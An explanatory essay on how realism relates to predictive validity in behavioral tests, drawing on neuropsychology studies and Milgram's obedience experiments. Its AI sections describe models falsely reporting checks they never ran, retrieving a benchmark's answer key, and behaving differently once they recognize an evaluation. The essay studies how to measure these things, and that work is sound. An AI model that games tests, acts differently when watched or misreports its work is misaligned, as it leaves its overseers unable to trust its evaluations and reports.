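# Surface Resemblance and Predictive Validity in Realistic AI Behavioral Tests

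## What makes a test realistic: four terms from psychology

A behavioral test of an AI system puts it in a situation and records what it does. The situation can be one question, a long conversation with a simulated customer, or a mock company with an inbox and a code repository. Many such tests measure capability, which is what a model is able to do. Others measure propensity, which is what a model tends to do in given circumstances. A model can have too little or too much of a propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a scale for answering beyond one's knowledge, on which models at −2 may withhold correct answers and models at +2 give confident answers that are often wrong. Regulators are also interested in propensities, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) lists the European Union's AI Code of Practice among the sources that use them to explain and predict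 what AI systems do.

Suppose a model working in a simulated office reports that it ran a safety check it never ran. This shows that the model can make such a false report, but someone deciding whether to release it needs to know whether it will do so in deployment, when real users or the developer's own staff give it real work. The usual reason for expecting that it will is that the scenario was realistic. But "realistic" stands for at least three properties, and a test can have one without the others. Psychologists faced the same problem with human subjects and have had terms for parts of it since the 1960s.

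### Lifelike situations and situations that subjects believe

In a 1968 handbook chapter, the social psychologists Elliot Aronson and J. Merrill Carlsmith distinguished two kinds of realism that critics of laboratory experiments tended to confuse. *The Art of Experimentation in the Laboratory and Online* (Wilson, Westgate and Aronson, 2025), the chapter's current edition, restates the definitions. Mundane realism is the extent to which the events of a study are likely to occur in the participants' ordinary lives. Experimental realism is the extent to which the situation involves the participants, so that they take it seriously and it affects them. A study can have both, neither, or only one.

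Their example is Cyberball, a procedure for studying social rejection. A participant plays an online game of catch with two other players, both controlled by a computer program. After a few throws, these two pass the ball only to each other. Few people encounter a game like this in daily life, so mundane realism is low. But most participants believe that two real people have excluded them, and they find it intensely unpleasant.

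Believing that a choice has real consequences can change what people do. Wilson and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which participants had 20 seconds to decide whether to let five mice receive a painful shock or press a button to shock a single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, but the participants thought the shocks would be real. Of these participants, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of people who only read a description said they would. Neither version resembles everyday life, so everyday resemblance cannot explain the 18-point gap. Belief may not be the only cause, since deciding under a deadline also differs from reading about one.

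Experimental realism combines belief with engagement. It is hard to say what engagement would be in a language model, and AI researchers have concentrated on belief, or its equivalent in a model, mostly by studying cases where it fails. They use the term evaluation awareness for a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. This recognition can change what a test measures. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) gives an example in which a model recognizes a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) and retrieves its answer key, so the score partly reflects skill at web research. In tests of propensities, a model that takes the situation for a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or just differently.

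Wilson and colleagues rank mundane realism as the least important of the kinds of realism they discuss. They want every experiment to have psychological realism, meaning that it triggers the same psychological processes as the corresponding situation in daily life. A deliberately dull task can be low in experimental realism and still reproduce everyday boredom very well. Nobody can directly observe that two processes are the same. Wilson and colleagues accept this, and say that only repeating a study in a variety of settings can firmly establish that its findings generalize. For a tester, then, psychological realism is a hypothesis about why behavior should carry over outside the test, and the tester still needs evidence that it does.

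### Resemblance and prediction

Clinical neuropsychologists test memory, attention or planning, and the people who refer patients increasingly want to know whether a patient can hold a job, drive or live alone. *Conceptualization of the term "ecological validity" in neuropsychological research* (Suchy, DesRuisseaux and colleagues, 2024) quotes two terms that Franzen and Wilhelm proposed for this purpose in 1996. Verisimilitude (roughly, resemblance) is the similarity of a test's method to "tasks and skills required in the free and open environment". Veridicality (roughly, prediction) is the test's ability to predict what happens in that environment.

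Marcotte, Schmitter-Edgecombe and colleagues (2022), in *Neuropsychology and the Prediction of Everyday Functioning*, give examples that show the difference. A test in which the patient searches a map or listens to a broadcast of lottery numbers resembles an everyday task. The Stroop test, in which a person names the ink color of a word that spells a different color, has almost no such resemblance. It might still predict driving, because a driver who is halfway across an intersection when the light turns red has to suppress the reflex to brake, but this would have to be checked against data.

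The four terms describe three properties: resemblance, being taken as real, and prediction. Mundane realism and verisimilitude are nearly the same idea, resemblance, except that the social psychologists had events in mind and the neuropsychologists had tasks and the skills they call for. Experimental realism concerns the subject's state of mind during the test. Veridicality is a measured relation between test scores and an outcome elsewhere, and a researcher can establish it without knowing what any subject thought. A test can therefore have either of these last two properties without the other. A patient who knows he is taking a Stroop test may still produce a score that predicts his driving. Another may believe every detail of a staged kitchen and still act differently than she would at home, where she has her own reminders and habits.

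The sources disagree about whether tests that resemble real situations also predict behavior in them. Zimmerman (2017), in *Ecological Validity*, writes that resemblance and prediction can be independent. Pinto, Dores and colleagues (2023), in *Ecological validity in neurocognitive assessment*, hold that generalization, their word for prediction, depends on how representative a test is of natural situations. They base this conclusion on a content analysis of about 80 articles, which is better evidence about how researchers talk about tests than about how tests perform, and they call for studies comparing the predictive value of more and less lifelike tests. In one earlier comparison, however, Ziemnik and Suchy (2019), in *Ecological validity of performance-based measures of executive functions*, found that an abstract task predicted older adults' handling of their medication better than a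 lifelike pillbox test did.

There is still a decent argument for resemblance. Marcotte and colleagues note that the closer a test comes to an everyday task, the less we have to infer to get from one to the other. That holds only if the test copies the task as the person performs it. Writing a check in a clinic resembles bill-paying for people who still write checks, but it is less informative about someone who pays online.

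The phrase "ecological validity", which many writers use here, is ambiguous. Suchy and colleagues found that researchers use it to mean resemblance, prediction, both or neither. *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) explains that the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who coined the phrase, meant something different by it, namely the correlation between a sensory cue and the object in the world that the cue indicates.

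### Who judges the resemblance

Psychologists have proposed that human raters score a study's stimuli, task and setting on two scales, from artificial to natural and from simple to complex. Holleman and colleagues are skeptical of such schemes and complain that researchers seldom state the criteria behind their judgments. A further problem with AI systems is that a model may respond to features a human rater would miss.

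The tested model, or another copy of it, can therefore serve as judge. In an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave complete transcripts to fresh copies of GPT-5.2 and asked them to tell ordinary use from evaluations. The copies labeled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of conventional tests as evaluations. They seem to have relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named solution.py. They also flagged 5.38% of real conversations, largely ones in which users were informally testing the model or wanted help with school assignments.

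A judge can also compare transcripts in pairs. Williams and colleagues showed a model one real and one simulated continuation of the same work session and asked it to pick the real one. If the simulation were perfect, the model would guess wrong half the time. The realism win rate applies a similar comparison to audits, in which one model probes another through a simulated conversation or task.

Having a fresh copy of the model read a finished transcript measures resemblance as a model sees it, but not whether the original model took the situation as real while producing the transcript. To measure that, researchers read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and look for statements that it is being evaluated. In the alignment evaluations of Williams and colleagues, which test for scheming and for cheating on tasks, the model wrote that it was under evaluation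 in between 1.2% and 26.8% of samples, although the fresh copies recognized nearly all of them as tests. In the remaining samples, the model may not have noticed, or it may have noticed and written nothing about it.

Researchers can compare a test set statistically with a sample of deployment conversations, without anyone judging individual transcripts. They can compare the length of conversations, the mix of topics, the number of tool calls and how these vary together. This can reveal that a test set contains the wrong mix of items even when each item is convincing, which someone reading single transcripts could not detect. Someone still has to choose which features to compare, and a match on those features does not guarantee a match on others.

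### A realistic item and a representative sample

Brunswik was especially concerned with the mixture of situations in a study. He accused his colleagues of a double standard because they worried about whether their subjects were a fair sample of people, but then generalized from a few hand-picked situations. His remedy, representative design, was to sample situations as well. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes a 1944 study in which an experimenter followed a student through her day at intervals over four weeks. At random moments, he had her estimate the size of whatever object she was looking at, 180 times in all. Brunswik thought that without such sampling, an experimenter can hardly tell whether a situation is normal or "a bearded lady at the fringes of reality".

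The bearded lady is real but unusual, and the same can be true of the prompts in an AI test. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts evaluations use prompts from actual users that had previously led models to misbehave. Each prompt is realistic, but the set is deliberately far from representative of what users send.

A test can measure a model's misbehavior accurately in each kind of situation and still give the wrong overall rate for deployment, if its mix of situations is different. The overall rate in deployment is the sum of *w* × *p* over all kinds of situation, where *w* is the share of each kind in deployment and *p* is the model's misbehavior rate within that kind. A test set with different shares, *v*, yields the sum of *v* × *p*. In a hypothetical example, one conversation in 1,000 gives a model an incentive to lie, and the model lies in 20% of those and never elsewhere. Its rate in deployment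 is 0.02%, but a test made up only of conversations with that incentive returns 20%.

Skewed sets are useful for testing how a model handles rare and dangerous requests, because a random sample would take a long time to supply enough of them. Williams and colleagues still consider such stress tests crucial. The skew is a problem when someone reads the result as the rate of a behavior in ordinary use. A representative set can also consist of artificial items. Dhami and colleagues count stimuli that an experimenter creates as representative design, provided they preserve the properties of the environment.

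### Criteria, grades of prediction and the simple guess

The criterion is the outcome outside the test that the test is supposed to predict, and criterion validity is how strongly test results relate to that outcome. Face validity is only the appearance of measuring the right thing. Researchers can claim it without data, but it has some practical value because patients readily accept tests that look relevant to their lives.

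Criteria also have problems. Neuropsychologists use patients' accounts of themselves, reports from relatives, clinicians' ratings, and records of employment or driving, and these do not always agree. Crashes, for example, are rare, are often reported to the authorities only when severe, and depend on mileage and other drivers. Marcotte and colleagues quote Goldstein's remark that tests and criteria are both surrogates for the abilities people care about. The misbehavior rate in deployment, the natural criterion for an AI test, is also a surrogate. The rates in the OpenAI study are based on what a grading model flagged in a filtered portion of ChatGPT traffic, which excluded business customers and conversations with attached files.

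Sometimes it is unclear whether any criterion exists. Economists who ask people what they would pay for something can in principle compare the answers with real payments. A language model has nothing at stake in its answer, so *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) treats criterion validity for these models as an open empirical question.

Where a criterion does exist, a test can predict it more or less precisely. The weakest form of prediction is ranking, where the models that misbehave more in the test also misbehave more in deployment. A test can rank models correctly even when all its numbers are far off, and a correct ranking is enough for a customer choosing between two models.

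A developer about to replace one model with another wants to know whether a given misbehavior will become more or less common. If both models take the same test, the test only has to rank them correctly. Often, though, the developer already knows the old model's rate in deployment and compares the forecast for the new model with that rate. A test that doubles every rate still ranks models correctly, but in this comparison it can predict an increase in misbehavior when the true rate will fall.

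The highest grade is predicting the rate itself, say 3 cases per 100,000 conversations, which is needed to estimate how many people will run into the problem. Williams and colleagues call this calibration the most ambitious measure of success, and point out that a well-calibrated forecast also predicts the direction of a change. However, a forecast that may be off by a factor of two is too imprecise to establish whether a 20% change will be an increase or a decrease.

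Incremental validity is how much a test improves prediction beyond an easier test or a simple guess. A test that predicts well may not be worth running if it adds little. Williams and colleagues had to beat the guess that each misbehavior would stay exactly as common as it was in the previous model's deployment. That guess requires no new test, and it is hard to beat when little changes between releases. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* examines whether measures of propensity improve prediction beyond measures of capability. Its experiment trains a statistical predictor of model performance on 18 capability measures alone, then again with propensity measures added, so any gain in accuracy comes from the propensity measures.

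### An invented example

The figures below are made up. A company has deployed three models, A, B and C, in that order, and knows how often each falsely claimed to have checked its work. It also has two tests. In the abstract test, a model must sort strings of symbols by an arbitrary rule, recheck every string, and then report how many it rechecked. The lifelike test takes place in a mock software firm, where a manager writes to ask the model whether it has tested its code.

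| Model | False reports in deployment, per 10,000 tasks | False reports in the abstract test | False reports in the lifelike test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10% | 6% |
| B | 6 | 20% | 9% |
| C | 18 | 40% | 3% |

The abstract test puts all three pairs of models in the right order, while the mock firm, which looks more realistic, gets only A and B right. When C replaced B, false reports in deployment tripled. The abstract test had predicted an increase, but the mock firm had predicted a decrease. C may have recognized the mock firm as a test and changed its behavior. Or perhaps false reports in deployment come from long, tedious jobs, which sorting symbols reproduces and a short exchange with a manager does not. We can't tell from the table which explanation is right, but C's chain of thought might help.

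The abstract test's raw scores are useless as forecasts of deployment rates, since C scores 40% on the test but has a rate of 0.18% in deployment. The company can convert the scores, though. Each time the abstract score doubles, the deployment rate triples, so the rate per 10,000 tasks is 2 × (score ÷ 10)^1.585, where the exponent is log 3 ÷ log 2. A new model D that scores 30% should have a rate of about 11 per 10,000. Williams and colleagues fitted the same type of curve to convert Challenging Prompts scores into rates. Real data scatter around such a curve, and three points are very few to fit one to. Three models are also few for checking the ranking, because they have only six possible orders and a worthless test would get the right one a sixth of the time.

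The simple guess for D is 18 per 10,000, the same as C. If D turns out to be 12, the guess was off by a factor of 1.5 and the converted score by a factor of about 1.05, so the abstract test was worth running. If D turns out to be 17, the guess was nearly right and the test made the forecast worse.

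## Lifelike and abstract tests of planning in older adults

In the invented example, an abstract test predicted behavior in deployment better than a lifelike one did. Neuropsychologists have made this comparison with real older adults. They gave each participant both kinds of test, then recorded how well the participants handled bills and appointments at home over three weeks. The tests measure executive functioning, the mental processes people use to plan, switch between tasks and hold back habitual responses.

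### Errands in a shopping street and at a desk

In 1991, the neuropsychologists Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with frontal-lobe injuries who did well on most standard tests but could not organize their daily lives. Shallice and Burgess sent them to a shopping street with a list of errands, a procedure that became the Multiple Errands Test. The patient has to buy a few things, find out some facts and be in a certain place at a certain time, while following rules such as entering a shop only to buy something. The difficulty is in fitting the errands together, since each one is easy on its own.

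The Modified Six Elements Test recreates this difficulty in a desk task. It belongs to the Behavioural Assessment of the Dysexecutive Syndrome (BADS), a set of six paper-and-pencil tasks meant to mimic daily life. The examinee has ten minutes for two storytelling tasks, two sets of arithmetic problems and two sets of objects to name, which is too little time to finish all six. The examinee must do at least part of each and never do two of the same type in a row. The score runs from 0 to 6. It is the number of tasks attempted, minus the number of rule breaks, minus one point for spending more than 271 seconds on any one task. The test resembles daily life in its demands more than its events, since few people name objects against the clock but most have to divide their time among several jobs without anyone telling them when to switch.

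Burgess, Alderman and colleagues (2006) set out the reasoning behind such tests in *The case for the development and use of "ecologically valid" measures of executive function*. They argue that traditional tests came almost by coincidence out of experimental research whose theories have since lost favor. Their examples include the Stroop test and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning. They propose building tests from what people have to do in daily life, so that a clinician could see more directly how a patient's performance relates to the patient's life. They accept that the older tests are useful, and claim only that the new approach could "in principle" yield better ones.

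An earlier paper from the group, *The ecological validity of tests of executive function* (Burgess, Alderman and colleagues, 1998), went further. In a passage quoted by Yana Suchy's group at the University of Utah, it said that tests that are a "formalized version of real-world activity" are "inherently ecologically valid". If the phrase refers to prediction, this implies that a test's design can guarantee its predictive validity before anyone has collected data.

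The data in the 1998 paper do not favor lifelike tests so clearly. In the study, 92 neurological patients and 216 controls took six tests, which yielded ten measures of executive functioning. Relatives or carers completed a questionnaire on each patient's everyday problems. All the tests, including the traditional ones, predicted at least some of those problems. Even so, Parsons, Carlew and colleagues later wrote in *The potential of function-led virtual environments for ecologically valid measures of executive function* that traditional measures often rest on constructs that may have little relevance to real-world behavior.

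### Ninety-three adults, two tests and three criteria

Suchy, Gereau Mora and colleagues (2024), in *Six elements test vs D-KEFS*, compared the Six Elements Test with four subtests of the Delis-Kaplan Executive Function System (D-KEFS), a traditional battery whose tasks don't resemble daily life. In these subtests, examinees connect numbers and letters in alternating order, list words that begin with a given letter or belong to a category, join dots into as many different designs as possible, and take a version of the Stroop test. All four subtests are timed, and the researchers averaged the results into one score.

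The participants were 93 adults aged 60 to 85 who lived independently and reported no dementia or other major neurological disorder. The researchers measured their daily functioning in three ways:

- **Self-report.** Participants rated their own independence in seven areas of daily life.
- **Laboratory tasks.** They found a number in a phone book, made change, read the ingredients on cans, found items on a shelf and read the instructions on medicine bottles. The score combined speed and errors.
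- **Home tasks.** Six days a week for three weeks, they did a short chore such as paying a utility bill, canceling a doctor's appointment or filling out a rebate form. They had to report back by email, telephone or post, as instructed for that day, within a time window that also changed daily. The score combined punctuality and accuracy.

The table gives the absolute value of each correlation. The last column shows how much of the variation in each criterion the D-KEFS explained beyond what the Six Elements Test explained.

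| Criterion | Six Elements Test | D-KEFS | Added by D-KEFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home tasks | .22 | .38 | 12% |
| Laboratory tasks | .12 | .51 | 25% |
| Self-report | .12 | .27 | 9% |

The D-KEFS predicted all three criteria, while the Six Elements Test predicted only the home tasks. After controlling for the D-KEFS score, the Six Elements Test made no statistically significant contribution to predicting any of them. The published coefficients imply that it added about 3% on self-report and about 2% on the home tasks, and that the two tests correlate at only about .18, which is low for two tests of the same ability.

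The D-KEFS has a much clearer lead on the laboratory tasks than on the home tasks. A standard test for comparing two correlations within one sample gives a *p*-value of about .002 for the gap between .51 and .12, but about .2 for the gap between .38 and .22. With 93 people, chance could easily produce the second gap.

In the self-report row, the D-KEFS alone explains about 7% of the variation (a correlation of .27), yet it adds 9% beyond the Six Elements Test. This is possible because the two tests correlate with self-reported problems in opposite directions. The published signs imply that people who did better on one test reported fewer problems, while people who did better on the other reported slightly more. Suchy and colleagues count the result as a success for the D-KEFS, but it is the weakest of the three.

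Speed might explain part of the .51, since faster people score better on both the D-KEFS subtests and the laboratory tasks. The researchers therefore controlled for processing speed, age, education, depression and general cognitive status. The D-KEFS still predicted all three criteria, although the result for the home tasks was barely significant (*p* = .049).

A composite of four subtests also has an advantage over a single test because it samples more abilities and averages out more noise. To check this, Suchy and colleagues correlated each subtest with each criterion, controlling for the Six Elements Test, and found that nine of the 12 correlations were significant. They conclude that even single traditional tests tend to outperform the lifelike one. This holds for the laboratory tasks, where the subtests' correlations ranged from .24 to .46. On the home tasks, they ranged from .15 to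 .29, which is not clearly better than the Six Elements Test's .22.

### How unreliability limits prediction

The Six Elements Test may also have done worse because it is a noisy measure. Test-retest reliability is the correlation between scores when the same people take a test twice. Earlier studies put it between .43 and .48 for the Six Elements Test and at .90 for the D-KEFS composite. Random error in a test weakens its correlation with everything else, and a formula from classical test theory gives the size of the effect:

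*observed correlation* = *true correlation* × √(*reliability of the test* × *reliability of the criterion*)

The true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. With a perfectly measured criterion, that ceiling is √.43 to √.48, or .66 to .69, for the Six Elements Test and √.90, or .95, for the D-KEFS. The laboratory tasks used as the criterion have a reported reliability of .85, which lowers the ceilings to between .60 and .64 for the Six Elements Test and .87 for the D-KEFS.

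Both tests' correlations fell far below these ceilings, so unreliability does not explain why they are low. It could still explain why one test's correlations are lower than the other's. Dividing each observed correlation by the square root of the test's reliability estimates what the correlation would be if the test had no measurement error. On the home tasks, this correction raises the Six Elements Test from .22 to between .32 and .34 and the D-KEFS from .38 to .40, which cuts the gap by about half. On the laboratory tasks, the corrected correlations are about .17 for the Six Elements Test and .54 for the D-KEFS, and the gap hardly changes.

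These reliabilities come from other samples, one of them a group of psychiatric patients. Reliability is usually lower in a group whose members have similar scores, and most of the healthy adults in this study scored near the top of the Six Elements Test. If the test's reliability in this study was .31, that would explain the whole gap on the home tasks. Explaining the gap on the laboratory tasks would require a reliability of about .05, which is implausibly low.

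Clinicians have to use the test as it is, noise included, so the uncorrected figures are the relevant ones for them. The correction matters to designers of new tests because it suggests that a lifelike format might predict home functioning nearly as well as an abstract one if it could be made more reliable. By the usual formula for lengthening a test, a clinician would have to average 10 to 12 equivalent versions of the Six Elements Test to reach a reliability of .90. People who have taken the test once also know what it is about, so later versions would no longer test whether they can organize an unfamiliar situation.

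Because scores cluster near the maximum, the test also cannot distinguish among most healthy people. When Suchy and colleagues left out two participants whose general cognitive scores were below the normal range, the link between the Six Elements Test and the home tasks lost significance (*p* = .055). They say that these two people drove the result. However, the rank-based correlation they used for this check fell only from .23 to .20, so the loss of significance exaggerates the change. They do not rule out that the Six Elements Test would outperform the D-KEFS in a more impaired group.

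### The home tasks as a criterion

The home tasks were closer to daily life than most criteria in this field because participants had to remember them and fit them in among their other obligations. The tasks also came after the tests, so a bad night's sleep before the testing session could not have lowered both scores. But the researchers invented the chores, set the deadlines and paid $4 for each task, so a person who met every deadline in the study may still forget to pay the electricity bill.

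Part of the evidence for these tasks is that 91% of the 81 participants with debriefing forms agreed that the tasks were similar to ones they typically did. This is reasonable support, but it is a judgment of resemblance, which Suchy and colleagues consider insufficient support for a test.

Of the three criteria, self-report and laboratory performance were correlated with each other, but neither correlated significantly with performance at home (*p* > .20 for both). Suchy and colleagues suggest that the home tasks were less structured and relied more on remembering to do things later, which would also explain why the Six Elements Test predicted only performance at home. A test's validity therefore depends on which part of daily functioning a clinician wants to predict.

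The laboratory tasks can also be seen as a lifelike test, since making change and reading medicine labels look much more like daily life than anything in the Six Elements Test or the D-KEFS. Yet they had no detectable relation to what the same people did at home, while the abstract battery correlated with it at .38. This may be stronger evidence against the claim that resemblance ensures prediction than the result in the paper's title.

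### Evidence from patients and younger adults

Results from people with brain injuries are more favorable to the Six Elements Test. Zakzanis, Yu and Jeffay (2011), in *The Ecological Validity of Executive-Type Neuropsychological Test Measures in Traumatic Brain Injury*, tested 71 patients an average of 2.6 years after injury. Patients who reported difficulties with daily activities differed significantly from those who did not on only two measures, the Six Elements Test and Rule Shift Cards, both from the BADS. The groups did not differ on card sorting, Trail Making, the Tower of London puzzle or an intelligence test. This pattern is consistent with the Six Elements Test working better in people who are impaired enough to fail it.

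The study is weaker evidence for resemblance in general. Rule Shift Cards, in which a person answers yes or no to playing cards by one rule and then another, is about as abstract as the D-KEFS. Zoo Map, a BADS task in which the person plans a route around a zoo, looks more like everyday planning but did not separate the groups. The study also made at least ten comparisons. If these were independent and no real differences existed, two or more would still be significant about 9% of the time.

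Schaeffer, Weerawardhena and colleagues (2022), in *Capturing daily-life executive impairments in adults*, randomly assigned 59 adults aged 18 to 49 to a traditional test battery or one supposedly relevant to daily life, which included the Six Elements Test. Neither battery was strongly related to the problems participants reported. The only significant model used the daily-life battery to predict difficulty regulating emotions. Its contributing measures were a gambling task and the contraction of a frowning muscle after a sudden noise, neither of which looks much like daily life. With about 30 people per battery, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

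Both studies relied on self-reports. In the Utah sample, self-reports had no detectable relation to performance at home, and an injury that impairs planning can also impair a person's awareness of the problem. The evidence on the other side is also limited because much of it comes from one laboratory. Suchy's group also ran the earlier comparison in which an abstract task beat a lifelike pillbox test, and about 50 of the 93 participants here had taken part in the group's previous studies.

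### The proposal to retire "ecological validity"

Suchy's group found conflicting uses of "ecological validity" in a review of 90 articles on lifelike tests of executive functioning. Only 28 of the articles defined the term. Fourteen definitions required both resemblance and prediction, ten required only prediction, and four required only resemblance. Some researchers called their tests ecologically valid even when their own data didn't support the label. In a 2009 study, for example, Mathilde Chevignard and colleagues defined ecological validity partly as the ability to predict daily functioning. They found no association between their test and two measures of functioning, but still called the test ecologically valid.

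The group's companion review, *Pitfalls in research on ecological validity of novel executive function tests* (2024), covers 32 articles in which researchers said they had demonstrated ecological validity. Only 60% based this claim on how well a test predicted outcomes. The others cited evidence such as participants' feedback or correlations with other tests. Most of the studies that examined prediction used rating scales and small samples, and did not control for other variables or for the number of comparisons. Studies of "naturalistic" tests were the least rigorous.

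Suchy and colleagues want the field to retire the term "ecological validity". Because it has two meanings, a clinician who reads that a traditional test lacks ecological validity may conclude that it cannot predict daily functioning, when the writer meant only that it does not resemble daily life. In their experiment, a definition that requires resemblance would exclude the D-KEFS however well it predicted, but would include the Six Elements Test because of one weak correlation. They would instead use "criterion validity", or more specifically "predictive validity" when researchers measure the outcome later and "concurrent validity" when they measure it at the same time.

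These replacements cover only prediction and leave resemblance without a name. Pinson, Janowski and Gross (2025), in *Reasons to Replace Term Ecological Validity with Terms Mundane Realism and External Validity*, also want to drop "ecological validity", which they found just as ambiguous in engineering publications. They propose "mundane realism" for resemblance and "external validity" for how far findings hold for other people and settings.

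The older usage persists in *Executive functions in adults*, a review of computerized test batteries, which repeats the criticism that the Stroop test and card sorting have low ecological validity. The review warns that such tasks may miss deficits that appear outside the laboratory. One result from the Utah study partly supports this warning. After the researchers controlled for the Six Elements Test, the D-KEFS version of the Stroop was the only subtest with no significant link to the home tasks. Its links to the laboratory tasks and to self-report were significant.

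## Milgram's obedience experiments and other laboratory studies

The older adults who took the Six Elements Test knew that it was a test. Social psychologists often can't let participants know this, because people who know what an experimenter is measuring may change their behavior. They have to invent a convincing situation and then check whether participants believed it. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of 1961 and 1962 are the standard example of low mundane realism combined with high experimental realism. Few people are ever ordered to give a stranger electric shocks, but the order put many of Milgram's participants under severe strain.

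### Shocks on command

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes an experiment with 40 men from the New Haven area who had volunteered for a study of memory at Yale. Each man met a stern experimenter and a mild-mannered accountant who posed as a second volunteer. A rigged draw made the participant the teacher and the accountant the learner. The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and told the teacher to punish every wrong answer with a shock, starting at 15 volts and adding 15 with each one. The highest switch was 450 volts, two steps past the label "Danger: Severe Shock".

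The learner never received a shock. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then made no further sound. The experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher balked, the experimenter had four set replies, the last being that the teacher had no other choice and must go on.

All 40 men went to at least 300 volts, and 26 of them (65%) continued to 450. Fourteen psychology students who read a description of the procedure had predicted, on average, that 1.2% would go that far. Participants sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen of the men laughed nervously, and one had a fit so violent that the experimenter halted the session. Afterwards, participants rated the pain of the last shocks at an average of 13.42 on a 14-point scale. Milgram concluded that, with few exceptions,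 they had believed the situation was real.

### The objection that participants saw through the deception

Orne and Holland (1968), in *On the Ecological Validity of Laboratory Deceptions*, doubted that participants believed the shocks were real. The experimenter could have done the teacher's job himself, which hinted that the teacher was the real subject. The experimenter also sat calmly through a man's apparent agony for a minor memory study. Milgram interpreted this calm as authority, but participants could equally have taken it as a sign that nobody was in danger. Orne and Holland compare them to a volunteer who releases a stage magician's guillotine, who may laugh nervously but knows that the person under the blade will be fine.

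In 1967, Holland ran a version of Milgram's experiment with two extra groups. He had a colleague warn one group that there would be something "fishy" about the study, and tell the other that the shocks were a tenth as strong as the labels indicated. Neither group differed significantly from the regular participants in obedience. Both also showed similar signs of anxiety to the regular participants, and an experimenter who did not know the group assignments could not tell the groups apart. So trembling and sweating do not prove that a participant believed in the shocks. When Holland questioned the regular participants carefully, three-quarters said they had not really believed the deception.

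Milgram's pain ratings may also be unreliable. Orne had described a "pact of ignorance", in which participants hide their suspicions to avoid spoiling the study and experimenters do not press them because they want to keep the data. The question itself presupposed that the learner had felt pain.

Holland's experiment is weaker evidence on whether disbelief changes behavior. If believing in the shocks strongly restrained people, the regular participants should have obeyed less than those who were warned. But most of the regular participants were skeptical too, so the groups may have differed too little in belief for any effect to appear.

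Orne and Holland also objected that, even if the deception were flawless, participants ordered to do something terrible in a laboratory would have reason to think it was safe. In an earlier study by Orne and Evans, five of six hypnotized people threw what appeared to be fuming nitric acid at an assistant, and so did all six who were only pretending to be hypnotized. Participants also reached into the acid for a coin with their bare fingers. They later said they had been sure that the researchers had taken precautions. None of the researchers' colleagues would do any of this when asked outside an experiment. Compliance in a laboratory may therefore reflect trust in researchers more than how people would behave elsewhere.

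### What participants later said they had believed

Milgram replied in 1972 that 80.1% of participants had said they believed the shocks were "fully" or "probably" real, according to Russell (2024), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*. The figure comes from a questionnaire that participants filled out after the study. Milgram's 1974 book, *Obedience to Authority*, breaks the answers down by what people had done:

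| Belief about the shocks | All respondents | Went to 450 volts | Refused to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully believed they were real | 56.1% | 47.9% | 62.5% |
| Had doubts, but thought they were probably real | 24.0% | 25.9% | 22.6% |
| Not sure | 6.1% | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| Thought they were probably not real | 11.4% | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| Certain they were not real | 2.4% | 3.8% | 1.4% |

In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) used an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata to reexamine how participants' belief in the shocks related to their obedience. In 18 of 23 variations of the experiment, participants who fully believed they were causing pain stopped at a lower average voltage than the rest. If belief made no difference, a split at least this lopsided in either direction would occur about 1% of the time.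 Perry and colleagues infer that skepticism inflated obedience.

Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris read the evidence differently. Their Scientific American article, *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, reports that obedient and disobedient participants had very similar levels of belief. The table can support either description. Full or probable belief was common in both groups, at 74% of those who went to 450 volts and 85% of those who refused, but full belief was clearly more common among those who refused.

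### If disbelievers obeyed more

The observed rate of obedience is a weighted average, *b* × *o*₁ + (1 − *b*) × *o*₂, where *b* is the share of participants who believed the shocks were real, *o*₁ is the believers' rate of obedience and *o*₂ is the disbelievers'. Only *o*₁ is evidence of whether people will knowingly hurt someone on command. If disbelievers obeyed more often than believers, the observed rate is higher than *o*₁.

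The table allows a rough estimate of how much too high the obedience rate is. It implies that about 44% of respondents went to 450 volts, including about 63% of those who thought the shocks were probably or certainly fake and about 37% of full believers. Leaving out everyone who thought the shocks were fake lowers the overall rate only to 41%, because there were few such people. A rate of 37% would still be disturbing, although it means that most people who were sure they were hurting someone refused to finish.

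These estimates depend on what participants said afterwards. *Milgram Revisited* (Smeulers, 2020) recounts that Milgram noted on Murata's analysis that participants would naturally be more likely to claim suspicion once the experiment was over. Someone who went to 450 volts has an obvious motive to say he never believed the shocks were real. If obedience caused the reported disbelief in this way, the true gap between believers and disbelievers is smaller than estimated. Careless or mistaken answers would instead mix the two groups and make the gap look smaller than it is.

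Interviews that Milgram's staff recorded right after the sessions do not settle whether participants believed the shocks were real. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) reports on 91 of these interviews. The most common reason obedient participants gave for continuing, cited by 72% of them, was that the learner was not really being harmed. But some may still have believed that the learner was being shocked, because the experimenter had told them that the shocks were painful but would cause no permanent damage.

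Russell, who developed the argument with Robert Gregory, thinks the deception only had to leave participants uncertain. A wall separated them from the learner, so even a skeptic could not be sure the shocks were fake. One man told the experimenter that he didn't believe in the shocks, but still refused to continue because he could not take the chance. On this view, the experiment measured how many people would put someone at risk because they suspected the shocks were fake. That is still an important finding, but it differs from Milgram's, since running a risk that one thinks is small is not the same as knowingly torturing someone.

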